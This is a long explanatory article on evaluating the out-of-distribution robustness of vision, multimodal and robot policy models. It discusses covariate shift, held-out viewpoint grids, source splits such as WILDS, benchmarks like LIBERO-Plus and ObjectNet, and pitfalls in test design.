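# Out-of-distribution robustness evaluation for vision and multimodal models

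## What out-of-distribution robustness means for a vision model

Out-of-distribution robustness is a vision model's ability to keep giving correct answers on images that differ in kind from the ones it learned from. A vision model is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes in an image and outputs information about it, such as the name of the main object. It learns to do this from example images, which show some conditions far more often than others. People mostly photograph buses upright, from the street, by day. The range of conditions in the examples and their relative frequency make up the model's training distribution. A test condition is out-of-distribution (OOD) for that model if it was absent or rare in those examples.

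In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered pictures of a detailed 3D school bus and passed them to Inception-v3, a Google classifier trained to recognize 1,000 categories using the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet. Inception-v3 classified the bus correctly in its usual position but not when it was flipped over. They also tested YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different photo collection. It found and named the bus in all 36 upright pictures, which turned the bus through a full circle at three distances, but in only 4 of another 1,350 poses. Alcorn and colleagues had picked those 1,350 poses because Inception-v3 failed on them with high confidence, so the result shows that failures carry over from one model to another, but not how often YOLOv3 would fail on a bus in a random pose.

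These models date from 2018 and have long been superseded, but newer models have the same weakness. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, rotated 17 kinds of object away from upright and measured an average accuracy drop of 29.5% across 38 networks, and 14.5% for the best network. Ollikka and Abbas (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, found that GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 were still brittle on such images, though Gemini 1.5 was the exception.

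### Why the usual test misses the overturned bus

The usual way to test a vision model is to shuffle a large set of labelled images, train on one part and test on the rest. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) accepts this random split as reasonable when the test images are supposed to resemble the training images. The split can't test how a model handles other kinds of images, because shuffling gives both parts the same biases. If one photograph in 10,000 shows an overturned vehicle, about one test image in 10,000 will too, and a model that fails on all of them will lose only about a hundredth of a percentage point of accuracy. If the set contains no overturned vehicles, the test won't detect this failure.

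Choosing between vision models by their scores on an ordinary random test split can favor the less robust one. In the experiments of *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026), models trained on fewer combinations of object properties did better on the ordinary test, since they had less to learn, but worse on combinations missing from training.

### Risk under P, risk under Q

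Some notation makes the blind spot exact. Write P for the distribution behind the training examples and Q for the distribution behind the test examples. Each example is a pair, an image X with its correct label Y. A loss L puts a cost on each answer, and the risk of a model f is its expected loss over everything a distribution can produce:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[L(f(X),Y)], \qquad R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim Q}\,[L(f(X),Y)]$$

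Training cannot minimise either of these directly. It works on the empirical risk, which *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines as the average loss over the training data. Call that $\hat R_P(f)$. The risk on the test distribution then splits into three parts:

$$R_Q(f) = \hat R_P(f) + [R_P(f) - \hat R_P(f)] + [R_Q(f) - R_P(f)]$$

The middle term is the error from having a finite sample, the term that classical learning theory controls. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that the last term is an additional error that arises at deployment, depends on Q, and can't be determined from training data drawn from P. It is zero if Q equals P. A random split estimates $R_P(f)$ and doesn't measure the last term.

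With the simplest loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, risk is the error rate. The last term is then the robustness gap, which is accuracy under ordinary conditions minus accuracy under changed conditions. The comparison is fair only if both tests use the same classes, since otherwise the gap also includes any difference in difficulty between the two sets of classes.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) compares models' errors on ordinary photographs from 200 ImageNet classes with their errors on paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions of the same classes. ResNet-50, a standard classifier, got 7.9% of the photographs and 63.9% of the renditions wrong, a gap of 56.0 percentage points. A version trained to resist pixel attacks had a smaller gap of 43.5 points but did worse on both sets, getting 25.1% of the photographs and 68.6%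 of the renditions wrong. The gap is therefore of little use without both error rates.

### Covariate shift, and what lies next to it

An overturned bus looks different from an upright one, but its label is still "bus". This is an example of covariate shift, in which the distribution of images differs between training, P(X), and test, Q(X), but the rule that links an image to its label, P(Y|X), stays the same. In semantic shift, the test data contains new classes. For example, a model trained only on buses and taxis can't correctly label a tram, even one photographed from the pavement like the training images, because "tram" isn't one of its possible labels.

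Papers use the term "semantic shift" inconsistently. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines it by labels that the training set lacks. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a change in P(Y|X), though its example is also a new class, a fox shown to a model for dogs and cats. Others call it concept shift. Covariate and semantic shift can also occur together. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) gives the example of a model for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. Noisy versions of those pictures are a covariate shift, but photographs of house numbers change both the style and the labels, so an evaluator couldn't attribute a failure on them to style alone.

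Covariate shift also assumes that the label can still be recovered from the image, and a viewpoint test can break this assumption unnoticed. A camera pressed against a bus records only a yellow panel, which no model or person could identify as part of a bus. Abbas and Deny found that their best network mistook a hammerhead shark for another kind of shark in poses that hid its head, and they thought a person would do the same. Alcorn and colleagues call the task of classifying an arbitrary pose ill-posed. Their most quoted figure is a median of 3.09% correct over random poses of 30 objects, but their random sampling also placed objects far from the camera, and distance had a large influence on the answers. Some of the errors in the remaining 97% therefore reflect small or uninformative pictures and have little to do with orientation.

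OOD robustness shares much of its vocabulary with OOD detection and adversarial pixel attacks. In OOD detection, a model should flag or refuse unfamiliar inputs, whereas a robust model should still label an overturned bus as a bus. Adversarial pixel attacks compute small pixel changes to fool a particular model, whereas a changed viewpoint can occur with any camera. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) places the bus experiments on the border with adversarial attacks, because part of that work involved searching for poses that would make the classifier fail. Such a search shows that bad poses exist, but estimating how often a model fails requires a sample of poses chosen without looking at the model's answers.

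### Absent, rare, in between, beyond

"Viewpoint" is the position of the camera relative to the object, and "pose" is the object's orientation in the scene. Walking around a standing bus changes the viewpoint, while tipping the bus over changes its pose. Either kind of change can show the underside of the bus, but the road and sky behind it will look different in the two cases.

If the training photographs show upright buses and differ only in camera height, at 0, 20 and 40 degrees above the horizontal, then a test at 30 degrees is interpolation, because the new angle lies between known ones. A test at 80 degrees, nearly overhead, is extrapolation, because it lies beyond all of them. If the training set also includes photographs of taxis from street level and from 80 degrees, the same overhead photograph of a bus becomes a test of recombination, because the training set now contains both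 buses and the overhead view, but never together. The name of the test therefore depends on the whole training set.

Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, built all three kinds of test, with a random split as the baseline, and trained more than 2,000 models on simple images with known factors such as size, colour and position. Scores on all three were mostly well below the baseline, though on the easier datasets models sometimes did nearly as well on interpolation and recombination as on the random split. Extrapolation remained difficult. Past the edge of the training range, models tended to give values closer to the training average. In the bus example, such a model might estimate the camera height at 35 degrees when the true height is 80. These models had to report the factor, whereas an object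 classifier has to name the bus whatever the factor's value, so the result is a warning about extrapolation in classifiers but can't be used to predict their accuracy.

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) uses a tidier design to test recombination. Two properties with n possible values each form an n × n grid of combinations. The model trains on exactly k combinations for each value and is tested on the ones it hasn't seen. Adding more values and covering more combinations in training helped, but adding more images of the same combinations did not. If that holds for viewpoints, another thousand street-level photographs of buses will do little to help a model recognize a bus from above, while overhead photographs of other vehicles may help considerably.

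Large training sets often contain combinations of objects and conditions that an OOD test assumes are missing. Uselis and colleagues counted adjective-noun pairs in LAION-400M, a public collection of web images with captions, and found many plausible pairs, such as "melted apple", that occur rarely or never. The difference between rarely and never matters because a model trained on no overhead photographs of buses must generalise to recognise one, while a model trained on fifty may simply have learned from those. As Abbas and Deny point out, adding a condition to the training data makes it in-distribution, so good results on it are no longer evidence of OOD robustness.

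Adding such examples to the training data may help little with new objects. Alcorn and colleagues trained an older classifier, AlexNet, on the bad poses of their 30 objects. Its median error on random poses of those objects dropped from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on seven other objects from the same classes it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The model had learned those particular objects in those poses and very little about poses in general, so a record of the training data has to list which objects appeared in which poses.

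### Three kinds of model

A classifier scores every category in a fixed list and answers with the one that scores highest. Inception-v3 and ResNet-50 work this way, and their answers are easy to grade.

CLIP, the best-known contrastive model, learned from 400 million images with captions. It turns images and texts into lists of numbers, and training moves an image's numbers closer to those of its own caption and further from those of other captions. To classify a picture, an evaluator writes a short text for each candidate label, such as "a photo of a school bus", and picks the label whose text has the numbers closest to the picture's. The wording of these texts can affect the results slightly. Abbas and Deny got slightly better results from CLIP with prompts that mentioned an unusual pose.

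Models such as GPT-4, Claude and Gemini take an image and a question and reply in words. They don't need a list of possible labels, so somebody has to decide whether "yellow coach" counts as correct. Both CLIP and these chat models are vision-language models (VLMs), since they process images and text together. Lin and colleagues argue that defining OOD by unseen categories doesn't work for VLMs, because their vocabulary is open and nobody can list the categories in their training data. A viewpoint test partly avoids this problem because it takes an object that everyone expects the model to recognize and changes the camera's viewpoint.

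### How anyone knows that a condition is new

One way to ensure that test images are out of distribution is to control the training data. For example, an experimenter can remove every image of a bus seen from above, train the model from scratch, and test it on those views. Yu and colleagues regard training from scratch as the pure and accurate protocol, but one that takes a lot of compute for large models. Starting from a pretrained network takes less compute but undermines the control, because the earlier training data may have included buses seen from above.

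Evaluators who cannot inspect a model's training data must infer whether a test set is out of distribution (OOD) for that model. ObjectNet uses photographs taken for the test set, with varied rotations, viewpoints and backgrounds, so no model that already existed could have trained on those exact files. But Yu and colleagues note that similar pictures may appear elsewhere, and that later training sets may include the test itself. Whether images are OOD also depends on the model. ImageNet's annotators were told to leave out paintings and drawings, while Instagram has many of them, so the renditions in Hendrycks and colleagues' test set are OOD for a model trained only on ImageNet but not for one also trained on Instagram.

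Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, make the same point about blur and noise, which were once absent from training data but are now common in web-scale datasets. To argue that their own distortions were newer, they searched LAION for images like those in the older test, compared how hard the two tests were for the same models, and measured how far each test's images lay from LAION's in a network's feature space. Difficulty is the weakest evidence of the three, since models can also struggle with familiar conditions. LAION can be searched because it is public, but Lin and colleagues observe that most leading VLMs are closed or release only the finished model. Evaluators of those models have no training dataset to search.

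Alcorn and colleagues used renderings of objects in unusual poses, such as an overturned bus, and also found real photographs of objects in such poses on the internet. Any model since trained on a broad crawl of the web may have had similar pictures in its training data. For such a model, an evaluator can reasonably say only that a bus on its roof was probably rare in that data.

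## Holding out viewpoints when the training data are known

An experimenter who builds the training set and trains a network on it from scratch knows that any view left out is new to that network, not just probably rare. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) used this control in *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations* to study whether a network can recognize a car model from a view it has seen only for other models. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, is the type of image network that ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 belong to.) For example, a network that has seen a Ford Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side could be tested on the Thunderbird from the side.

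### One cell in every row and column

Madan and colleagues arrange their images in a square grid, with a row for each category and a column for each viewpoint, so that each cell holds the images of one category from one viewpoint. They then proceed in three steps:

1. They hold out one cell in each row and each column for testing. No network ever trains on these cells.
2. From the remaining cells they pick a training set that has the same number of cells in every row and every column.
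3. They train new networks on larger and larger numbers of cells, but keep the total number of training images the same.

Take five car models and five ranges of camera angle, running from the front of the car (0°) to its side (90°). One way to fill in the grid is this:

| | 0–18° | 18–36° | 36–54° | 54–72° | 72–90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Car B | 4 | test | 1 | 2 | 3 |
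| Car C | 3 | 4 | test | 1 | 2 |
| Car D | 2 | 3 | 4 | test | 1 |
| Car E | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | test |

The smallest training set contains the cells marked 1. The next adds the cells marked 2, and so on, giving sets of 5, 10, 15 and 20 cells. Each set has 12,000 images, so each cell supplies 2,400, 1,200, 800 or 600 images, respectively.

Training includes every car and every angle but leaves out the five combinations on the diagonal, so the test measures whether the network can recognize new combinations of familiar cars and angles. The total number of training images is fixed. If each added combination brought 600 more images, the network trained on 20 combinations would see four times as much data as the one trained on 5, and it would be unclear whether the extra images or the extra combinations had helped.

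In the 5-cell training set, each car appears from only one angle, so a network can classify every training image correctly from the angle alone. Such a network would label a frontal image of car A as car E, because every frontal training image showed car E. With ten cells, each angle goes with two cars, so the angle alone no longer identifies the car. This is one plausible reason why more combinations could help even without more images.

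### More combinations, the same number of images

Madan and colleagues ran the design on four main image sets:

| Image set | What it shows | Grid | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| iLab-2M (a subset) | Photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable | 6 × 6 | 70,000 |
| Biased-Cars | Rendered cars in city streets, with clutter and varied lighting | 5 × 5 | 3,400 |
| MNIST-Position | Handwritten digits in nine places | 9 × 9 | 54,000 |
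| MNIST-Scale | Handwritten digits in nine sizes | 9 × 9 | 54,000 |

The digit sets use "viewpoint" loosely to cover position and size, so only the two vehicle sets are relevant to camera viewpoint. Biased-Cars has the same layout as the worked example. Its 3,400 images are divided among the cells used for training, which gives 680 images per cell with five cells and 170 with twenty.

Each network had to predict both the category and the viewpoint. The main score is the geometric mean of the two accuracies, so a high score requires doing well on both tasks. A network with 90% on one and 10% on the other scores 30%. As the number of training combinations grew, the score on unseen combinations rose substantially on all four image sets. The score on new images of the trained combinations fell somewhat because each category and viewpoint had become more varied. The two accuracies, measured separately,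 did not always rise as combinations were added, which Madan and colleagues attribute to the random choice of combinations.

They also compared two ways of building the network. A shared network runs the image through one stack of layers and splits only at the end, into one branch for the category and one for the viewpoint. The alternative uses a separate network for each task. Shared networks did as well or slightly better on the trained combinations, but separate networks did much better on unseen ones. This held for ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and for four other network designs. Separate networks still generalized much better when they had an eighth as many neurons as a widened shared network, so size does not explain the difference.

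Here too, an ordinary random split would favor the less robust choices, namely fewer training combinations and shared networks.

Diversity might help only because a network trained on more cells is more likely to have seen the same car from an angle right next to the held-out one. To check this, Madan and colleagues started with a training set containing the angles closest to the held-out cells, and each larger set added angles further away. Accuracy on the held-out cells still rose, even though the added images looked less and less like the test images. They ran this check on separate networks but not on shared ones.

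### A possible mechanism, and its limits

Madan and colleagues also looked inside the networks for neurons that respond to one category from every angle. For each neuron they average its activity in each cell of the grid and rescale the averages to run from 0 to 1. The neuron's preferred category is the row with the highest average. Write $\hat a$ for that row's average and $\bar a$ for the average over all other rows. The neuron's selectivity S, its invariance I and its specialization Γ are then

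$$S = \frac{\hat a - \bar a}{\hat a + \bar a}, \qquad I = 1 - (\max_j a_j - \min_j a_j), \qquad \Gamma = \sqrt{S \cdot I}$$

where $a_j$ is the neuron's activity for its preferred category from viewpoint j. Suppose a neuron's activity for the Thunderbird varies between 0.8 and 1.0 with the angle and averages 0.9, while its average for other cars is 0.1. Then S, I and Γ all equal 0.8. A neuron that responds fully to the Thunderbird from the front and not at all from the side has an invariance of 0, and so a specialization of 0. (For neurons that respond more selectively to viewpoint, the roles of category and viewpoint swap.)

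Specialization rose with the number of training combinations and was higher in separate networks, as was accuracy on unseen combinations. Madan and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, since no experiment forced neurons to specialize to test whether accuracy would rise.

The objects in these experiments were all rigid, and the grid has no axis for changes in shape, such as a cat curling up or stretching out while the camera angle stays fixed. The main test also covers only angles that the network had seen on other cars. Madan and colleagues also tested the trained networks on views of the cars from side to back, a range that no training image covered, and again found that more training combinations and separate networks helped.

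In a second additional test, Madan and colleagues used UIUC 3D, a dataset of photographs of everyday objects. Fitting it to an 8 × 8 grid left only 1,700 images for training. Training on more combinations of category and viewpoint again improved accuracy on unseen combinations, but accuracy remained low, even when they used all 4,500 images outside the test cells. This shows the risk of relying on a small dataset, since an evaluator with only UIUC 3D might have concluded that networks can barely recombine categories and viewpoints.

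Madan and colleagues trained every network from scratch. If they had used pretrained networks, the comparison between 5 and 20 cells could still be informative, since both networks would have had the same pretraining. But it would be unclear whether the held-out view was new to them.

### Corners, gaps and edges

The grid tests only recombination. Schott and colleagues withheld data from the same image sets in several ways. Each set contains an image for every combination of its factors, so a rule about factor values completely determines which images go into training.

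| Split | What the training set lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A random selection of images | Sizes and positions mixed in both parts |
| Recombination | One corner of the space of factor values | Large objects at the far right, though training has large objects elsewhere and small ones at the far right |
| Interpolation | Values at regular gaps inside the range | Train on sizes 1, 3 and 5, test on 2 and 4 |
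| Extrapolation | Every value past a threshold | Train on horizontal positions 0 to 24, test on 25 to 31 |

About 30% of the images are used for training under every rule, so the amount of training data is roughly the same. Cutting off a corner is harsher than holding out one cell per row and column because it removes a block of neighbouring combinations. Combinations in the middle of that block have no close neighbours in the training set.

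The models had to estimate each factor's value, and Schott and colleagues scored factor i by

$$R^2_i = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}_i}{\sigma_i^2}$$

where MSE is the mean squared error on the test images and σ² is the factor's variance over the whole image set. A score of 1 is perfect. A score of 0 means that the error is as large as the variance, so the model does no better than someone who always answers with the overall average.

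To see where the errors came from, they next moved only one factor outside its training range and scored each factor separately. When the position was unfamiliar but the size was not, the models still estimated size nearly as well as on a random split, though less consistently. The errors were mostly confined to the unfamiliar factor. Changing the camera height in a test can therefore make height estimates less accurate without affecting color estimates, and an average over all factors would understate the failure on height.

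They expressed the pull towards the training average as a ratio:

$$r = \frac{|\text{estimate} - \text{training average}|}{|\text{true value} - \text{training average}|}$$

If the training cameras averaged 20 degrees above the horizontal and a model estimates 35 degrees for a camera at 80, r is 15/60, or 0.25. Most values of r were between 0 and 1. On three of the four image sets, different models' estimates for unfamiliar values correlated with one another at 0.57 or higher, but correlated negatively with the true values. Agreement between several models on an unfamiliar view is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

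Two of their checks are worth copying. The first dealt with ambiguous labels in dSprites, a dataset of simple flat shapes. A square turned by 90 degrees looks exactly like the original, so the rotation label is partly a guess. Removing the ambiguous rotations raised most scores on the random split to nearly perfect, but large drops remained on the other splits, so bad labels could not explain the whole problem. The second check compared the photographed and computer-generated versions of MPI3D, a dataset of objects on a robotic finger. Scores on the two were about the same, which is mildly reassuring for tests that use rendered objects.

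Pretraining makes one of their results hard to interpret. Networks pretrained on ImageNet did better on MPI3D on average than the same designs trained from scratch. ImageNet may have taught them features that work for any camera height, or it may have included objects seen from the withheld heights, and either could explain the higher scores.

### Holding out a hospital or a camera site

Real photographs rarely come with a label for every factor, but they usually come with a record of where they were taken. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, used such records to build ten datasets, most of them made of images. They call each source a domain. If $P_d$ is the distribution of examples from domain d, the training distribution is a mixture:

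$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d$$

In what Koh and colleagues call domain generalization, the training and test data have no domains in common. In subpopulation shift, every test domain also appears in training but the proportions change, and the usual score is the accuracy on the worst domain. In one of their examples, a model that classifies land use in satellite images has 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, a difference that a single average would hide.

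The tumor-detection dataset contains 455,954 small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the test images come from a hospital that supplied no training images. The wildlife dataset contains 203,029 photographs of 182 animal species from 323 camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when something warm or moving passes. The training photographs come from more than 200 of these cameras, and the test photographs come from entirely different ones.

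Source splits are realistic because wildlife classifiers have to work on photographs from cameras installed after training. They are also hard to interpret because a new camera trap changes the angle, lighting, colors, background, vegetation and frequency of each species all at once. The change in species frequency breaks the assumption of pure covariate shift. A blurred brown shape is more likely to be a deer in a forest full of deer, so the best label for the same image can depend on the site. A drop in accuracy at new sites therefore doesn't show that the change in viewpoint caused it.

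Koh and colleagues also chose datasets on which performance dropped. They examined and left out several others, including object recognition for self-driving cars in different locations, where the source changed but performance didn't drop appreciably. That is sensible for a suite meant to help people develop better methods, but it means WILDS can't be used to estimate how often a new source lowers performance.

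With a pretrained network, the evaluator can claim even less. Knowing that no labelled training image came from the test hospital does not establish whether the pretraining images included similar slides, or even slides from that hospital.

### Choosing a model on the test domain

Researchers usually train many versions of a model with different settings and report one. If they report the version that did best on the test domain, such as a hospital held out of training, that domain has influenced the result even though no version was trained on its data.

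Part of the harm comes from luck. Suppose 20 versions each have a true accuracy of 60%, and the test has 400 images. Each score then has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 65% on average without being any better than the rest. Versions usually get many of the same images wrong, so the actual gain from luck would be smaller.

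A larger test set reduces the luck, but the best settings may still differ from one hospital's stains to another's, and choosing by test score picks those that suit the test hospital. A developer sending the model to a new hospital would not have test scores from that hospital to guide the choice. DomainBed, a test suite that Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz released in 2020, therefore separates results for models chosen on the training domains from results for models chosen on the test domain.

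A better arrangement uses a third group of domains for validation. For satellite images, Koh and colleagues train on years before 2013, validate on 2013 to 2015, and test on 2016 and later. The validation years are also new to the model, so researchers can use them to select for settings that carry over to later images without using the test years.

Madan and colleagues' experiments have this problem to some degree. They added training images until accuracy on the held-out combinations levelled off, and they used the same measure to choose how long to train. Every network on a given image set got the same number of images and the same training length, so the comparisons between networks are probably sound, but the absolute accuracies may be slightly too high.

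### Frozen encoders and a memory of known views

Few evaluators can train a large model from scratch, but they can still control what the model sees after pretraining. Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* with seven pretrained encoders (networks that turn an image into lists of numbers), including CLIP's image encoder. They froze the encoders' weights and tested whether numbers computed from one view of an object would help find its parts in another.

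The encoder divides an image into small patches and produces a list of numbers for each. Lilova and colleagues store the patches from reference views in a memory, along with labels for what each patch shows, such as a sofa or the background. For each patch in a new view, they find the 30 most similar stored patches and combine their labels into a prediction. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by their combined area, averaged over 15 object categories and the background.

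The photographs come from MVImgNet, which shows everyday objects from many angles. Lilova and colleagues sorted the views into seven groups at 15° intervals from 0° to 90°, then left progressively more groups out of the memory. The table gives their scores for three of the encoders. DINOv3 learned from unlabeled images, and TIPS is one of the encoders that performed poorly with few reference views.

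| Views in memory | Test views | Largest distance to a view in memory | DINOv3 | CLIP | TIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, 30°, 60°, 90° | 15°, 45°, 75° | 15° | 0.809 | 0.755 | 0.667 |
| 0°, 45°, 90° | 15°, 30°, 60°, 75° | 15° | 0.803 | 0.748 | 0.647 |
| 0°, 90° | 15° to 75° | 45° | 0.790 | 0.734 | 0.588 |
| 0° | 15° to 90° | 90° | 0.773 | 0.701 | 0.462 |

Lilova and colleagues call these four levels easy, medium, hard and extreme. In the first two, every test view is 15 degrees from a stored one, so the tests are nearly the same, as are the scores. The first three levels involve interpolation, and only the extreme level involves extrapolation. At that level, DINOv3 lost little of its easy score, while TIPS lost almost a third. Most of the decline in the extreme test came with the first small turns. Only TIPS lost more than a tenth of its 0° score in a single 15-degree step, between 15°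 and 30°.

Lilova and colleagues measure angles from the first picture of each object, so 0° could be the front of one sofa and the back of another. The test therefore measures how far the camera has turned, and can't show whether an encoder does worse on unusual views than on canonical ones. The average also includes the background, on which all the encoders do well, so it falls less than it would for the objects alone.

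The pretraining data matter most when we try to explain the ranking. Lilova and colleagues suggest that the DINO encoders did well because their training rewards consistent features across altered copies of an image. That may be true, but the encoders also learned from different images, and some may have seen many more sofas from behind. The experiment shows which encoder is most useful to somebody who has labelled views from only one side, but it can't show that DINOv3 generalizes to views it never saw. Testing this would require retraining the encoders without those views, as researchers have done for CLIP with other kinds of image.

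### Robots with a moved camera

Evaluators have similar partial control when they test robot policies. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot arm. Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations of the tasks. LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks of this kind with a standard camera position, and many models succeed on more than 90% of them.

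In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the conditions without retraining the models. In one group of changes, they moved the scene camera back to as much as twice its normal distance, moved it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, or turned it on the spot by 2 to 10 degrees.

| Model | Success with the standard camera (%) | Success with a moved camera (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 |
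| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 |

The two OpenVLA-OFT rows show why it matters which camera moves. The full model also has a camera on the robot's wrist, which Fei and colleagues left unchanged, so its 59.7% was measured with one changed view and one normal view. In a separate test, they replaced the main camera's image with plain black, and three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts using the wrist camera. A model can therefore get a respectable score when the main camera is moved by relying on the wrist camera.

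A model can also recognize the bowl and still fail the task, because it has to turn a position in the picture into a movement in space, and that relation changes when the camera moves. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a model that expresses its movements relative to a local frame computed from what it observes, instead of a fixed frame for the whole scene. The model reached 69.7% on the camera tests. The paper attributes this to the local frame, which it says compensates for part of the change in viewpoint before the model computes a movement. If so, some of the poor scores in the table come from how models represent movements and are weak evidence about their vision.

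Fei and colleagues then turned their changes into a fixed benchmark of 10,030 tasks, 1,599 of them with a changed camera. They removed tasks that all or most of their baseline models had solved. Camera scores on the final benchmark are slightly lower than those in the table, for example 56.4% for OpenVLA-OFT, as expected after removing easy tasks. The benchmark is useful for comparing models but overstates how often a randomly moved camera would make them fail.

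Later papers use the benchmark in two ways. *DIVA* (2026) describes the official protocol, in which a model trains only on the standard LIBERO demonstrations and attempts each changed task once. Other developers add demonstrations from varied cameras. When Fei and colleagues did this, success on the camera tests rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. However, their new training cameras differed from the test cameras by only 5 degrees. The test positions were therefore hardly out of distribution, although the result does show that a model can learn the tasks from them.

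*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports results for models trained with and without moved cameras. A model trained only with the standard camera succeeded in 91.1% of standard tasks and 16.8% of tasks with a changed camera. Adding LIBERO-Plus camera data raised success with a changed camera to 74.7% but lowered success on standard tasks to 78.7%. The paper's own method, which uses pairs of images showing the same moment from two cameras, reached 94.2% on standard tasks and 87.2% with a changed camera. Only the 16.8% measures performance with a changed camera when the demonstrations contain no moved cameras. The 74.7% and 87.2% measure how well different kinds of training repair the problem.

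Recent models have improved on the original test, but unevenly. *ΔWAM* (2026) trained on the official demonstrations and reached 87.8% over the whole benchmark, the best total in its comparison. On the camera tests it reached 60.9%, 14.9 points behind the best competitor. Camera tests make up only 16% of the benchmark, so a model could fail every one of them and still score 84% overall, which makes the total a poor measure of robustness to viewpoint. With one attempt per task, a camera score near 60% has a standard error of at most about 1.2 points from chance in the attempts. The 14.9-point gap is far too large to come from that, but the paper reports only one trained model, so variation between training runs is unmeasured.

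The fine-tuning demonstrations are known, but the earlier training data are much harder to account for. OpenVLA was trained on more than 970,000 robot recordings before being fine-tuned on LIBERO, and its image encoders had been pretrained before that. OpenVLA's score of 1.1% is still clear evidence of failure, because any moved cameras in the earlier data evidently didn't help enough. π0-fast's 66.4% is harder to credit to generalization, since its earlier data may have covered similar camera positions. Fei and colleagues attribute the robustness of π0 and π0-fast to diverse training, but π0 scored only 15.8% with a moved camera, so diverse training can't be the whole explanation.

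## Building test images of familiar objects from unfamiliar viewpoints

To test whether a model recognizes a teapot from below, an evaluator usually has to make the images, because ordinary photo collections contain few such pictures. The evaluator can photograph real objects, render 3D models of them, or have a program search for viewpoints at which a particular model fails. The methods differ mainly in how much of the scene stays the same when the viewpoint changes.

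### Photographs taken to instruction

In 2019, Andrei Barbu and colleagues released ObjectNet, a set of 50,000 photographs of household objects in 313 categories. Crowdworkers took the photographs with a phone app, varying the object's rotation, the background and the camera's viewpoint. ImageNet also contains 113 of these categories, so researchers can test ImageNet classifiers on them without further training. Classifiers scored about 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet's photographs in these shared categories than on ImageNet.

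The cause of the drop is hard to identify because rotation, background and viewpoint all change together. The chairs in ObjectNet are also different chairs from those in ImageNet, so there is no score for the same chair standing upright in a dining room. The method also limits the objects to common, movable ones that are not very large, very small, fragile or dangerous, which rules out buses.

*ObjectNet Dataset* (Borji, 2020) attributes some errors on ObjectNet to pictures that contain several objects, a cause that has little to do with viewpoint. An ImageNet classifier gives one label to a whole picture. ImageNet pictures often show a single object close up, while ObjectNet pictures often show several. If the correct label is "banana" and the classifier names the bowl next to the banana, the answer counts as wrong.

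Borji drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 photographs from the shared categories, then ran six classifiers on the boxed regions and on the whole photographs. With his code, accuracy was about 20 to 30 points higher on the boxed regions. For bananas, it rose from 26.88% to 70.3%.

However, Borji's scores on whole photographs were lower than the published ones, and he couldn't investigate why because the original code was unavailable. Compared with the published scores, the boxes recovered about 10 to 15 points, which would leave a drop of roughly 25 to 35. Even in his best case, where boxes add 30 points to the published scores, at least 15 points of the drop remain.

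Besides removing clutter, cropping to the boxes may help by making the object larger in the image that the network receives, because a classifier resizes its input to a fixed size. Boxes don't fix bad labels, and Borji found a pillow, a skirt and a tray that were mislabeled. He also found objects partly hidden by the hand holding them, and some that he thought people would find extremely hard to recognize.

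Object detectors provide another way to test whether clutter explains the drop in accuracy, since they are built to find objects in busy scenes. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (Borji, 2022) tested two detectors on 5,875 ObjectNet photographs from 29 categories. One of them, EfficientDet, had an average precision (a score that rewards finding objects and penalizes false finds) of 51.2 on COCO, the photo collection used to train it, and 23.9 on ObjectNet. The other fell from 49.1 to 20.3. This suggests that clutter isn't the whole explanation, but the scores may exaggerate the drop. Each ObjectNet photograph has a box for only one object, so a detector that correctly finds a second one may lose points for it.

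### Photographs found by searching

For *OOD-CV*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021) collected photographs in which only one factor, such as pose or shape, is unusual. They searched the web for odd combinations such as "car+hotdog", discarded images with several unusual factors, and sorted the rest by which factor was unusual. For pose and shape, they mainly used PASCAL3D+, a set of photographs labelled with each object's 3D orientation. They split it so that no test pose appeared in the training set, then added images from the web. Three annotators removed training images that looked too similar to test images.

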